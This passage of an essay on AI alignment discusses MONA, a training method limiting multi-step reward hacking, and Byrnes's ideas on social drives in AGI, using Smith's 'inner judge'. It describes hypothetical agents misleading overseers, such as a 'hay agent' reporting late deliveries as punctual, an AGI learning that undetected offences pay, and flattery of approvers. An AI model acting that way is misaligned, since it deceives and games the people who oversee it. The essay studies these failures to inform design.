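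People normally hope that a judge will learn from results. A dealer who hears that his lame horse threw its rider ought to think worse of having kept quiet. But if the overseer changes his ratings whenever results come in, the agent can once again earn approval by producing results that mislead him. MONA gives up some learning for safety. Its overseer also can't reward a good move that he doesn't understand. The Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol baffled top players and later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would hardly ever find such a move. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still control by watching for cheating and correcting it.

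MONA also does nothing about cheating that takes a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the action he is rating. The hay agent's slow drift happens entirely through such steps, each time describing one late delivery as punctual. The researchers advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. He could evaluate a hay delivery accurately if he saw the date, but an inner judge depends on the agent for the date.

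### Contact with real people

Smith thought that real spectators wake the inner judge, and in the model of late deliveries, frequent complaints kept the standard from drifting far. But a person makes far more private judgments than anyone else could check. Byrnes suggested in 2025 how a few real encounters might shape many private thoughts. He thinks that inborn responses to faces, voices and touch train a part of the brain to recognise when another person is involved. In his account, that part learns only while somebody is present but keeps working when the person is alone.

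He illustrates this by imagining that a supernatural being offers him a button. If he presses it, a distant planet of billions of happy aliens will vanish, his spouse will get a small bubble tea, and no one will ever know. He wouldn't press it, because the thought of the aliens' suffering hurts him immediately. An AGI that suffers only when someone catches it would learn from each undetected offence that such offences are worth committing. In Byrnes's account, people don't learn that wronging absent friends is worthwhile, partly because the brain doesn't revise its sense of who matters while those friends are away.

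An inner judge could follow the same rule. If the hay agent's judge changed his standard only when a real customer responded, the agent's own reports could not change it.

Byrnes has since withdrawn part of the argument. He now thinks that pausing the learning doesn't by itself make anyone kind, and that it produces things like phobias and risk aversion. The aliens are protected because the reward depends on whether he believes they are happy. So the hay agent's judge would also have to care whether the customer really had her hay. Otherwise the judge would only preserve whatever standard he already had.

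It is also unclear how much contact a judge needs. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes's imagined optimist hopes designers could adjust some setting so that an AGI stayed decent with little contact. The pessimist replies that real encounters keep the labels tied to the world, so the dilemma about updating would return. Designers would have an advantage over parents because they could choose whose approval the AGI cared about. Byrnes would still include approval from real people, although he expects it to teach some flattery along with respect for others.

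A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* objected that human compassion has often failed even toward people nearby. For most of history, people lived beside slaves, saw them suffer and had no qualms about it. The reader thinks people extended their sympathies largely through culture and reasoning, until ideas that had once seemed unnatural felt right to some people. If so, a judge that learned only from the people in front of it would be hard to corrupt in private, but it could not have learned from a book that slavery was wrong.
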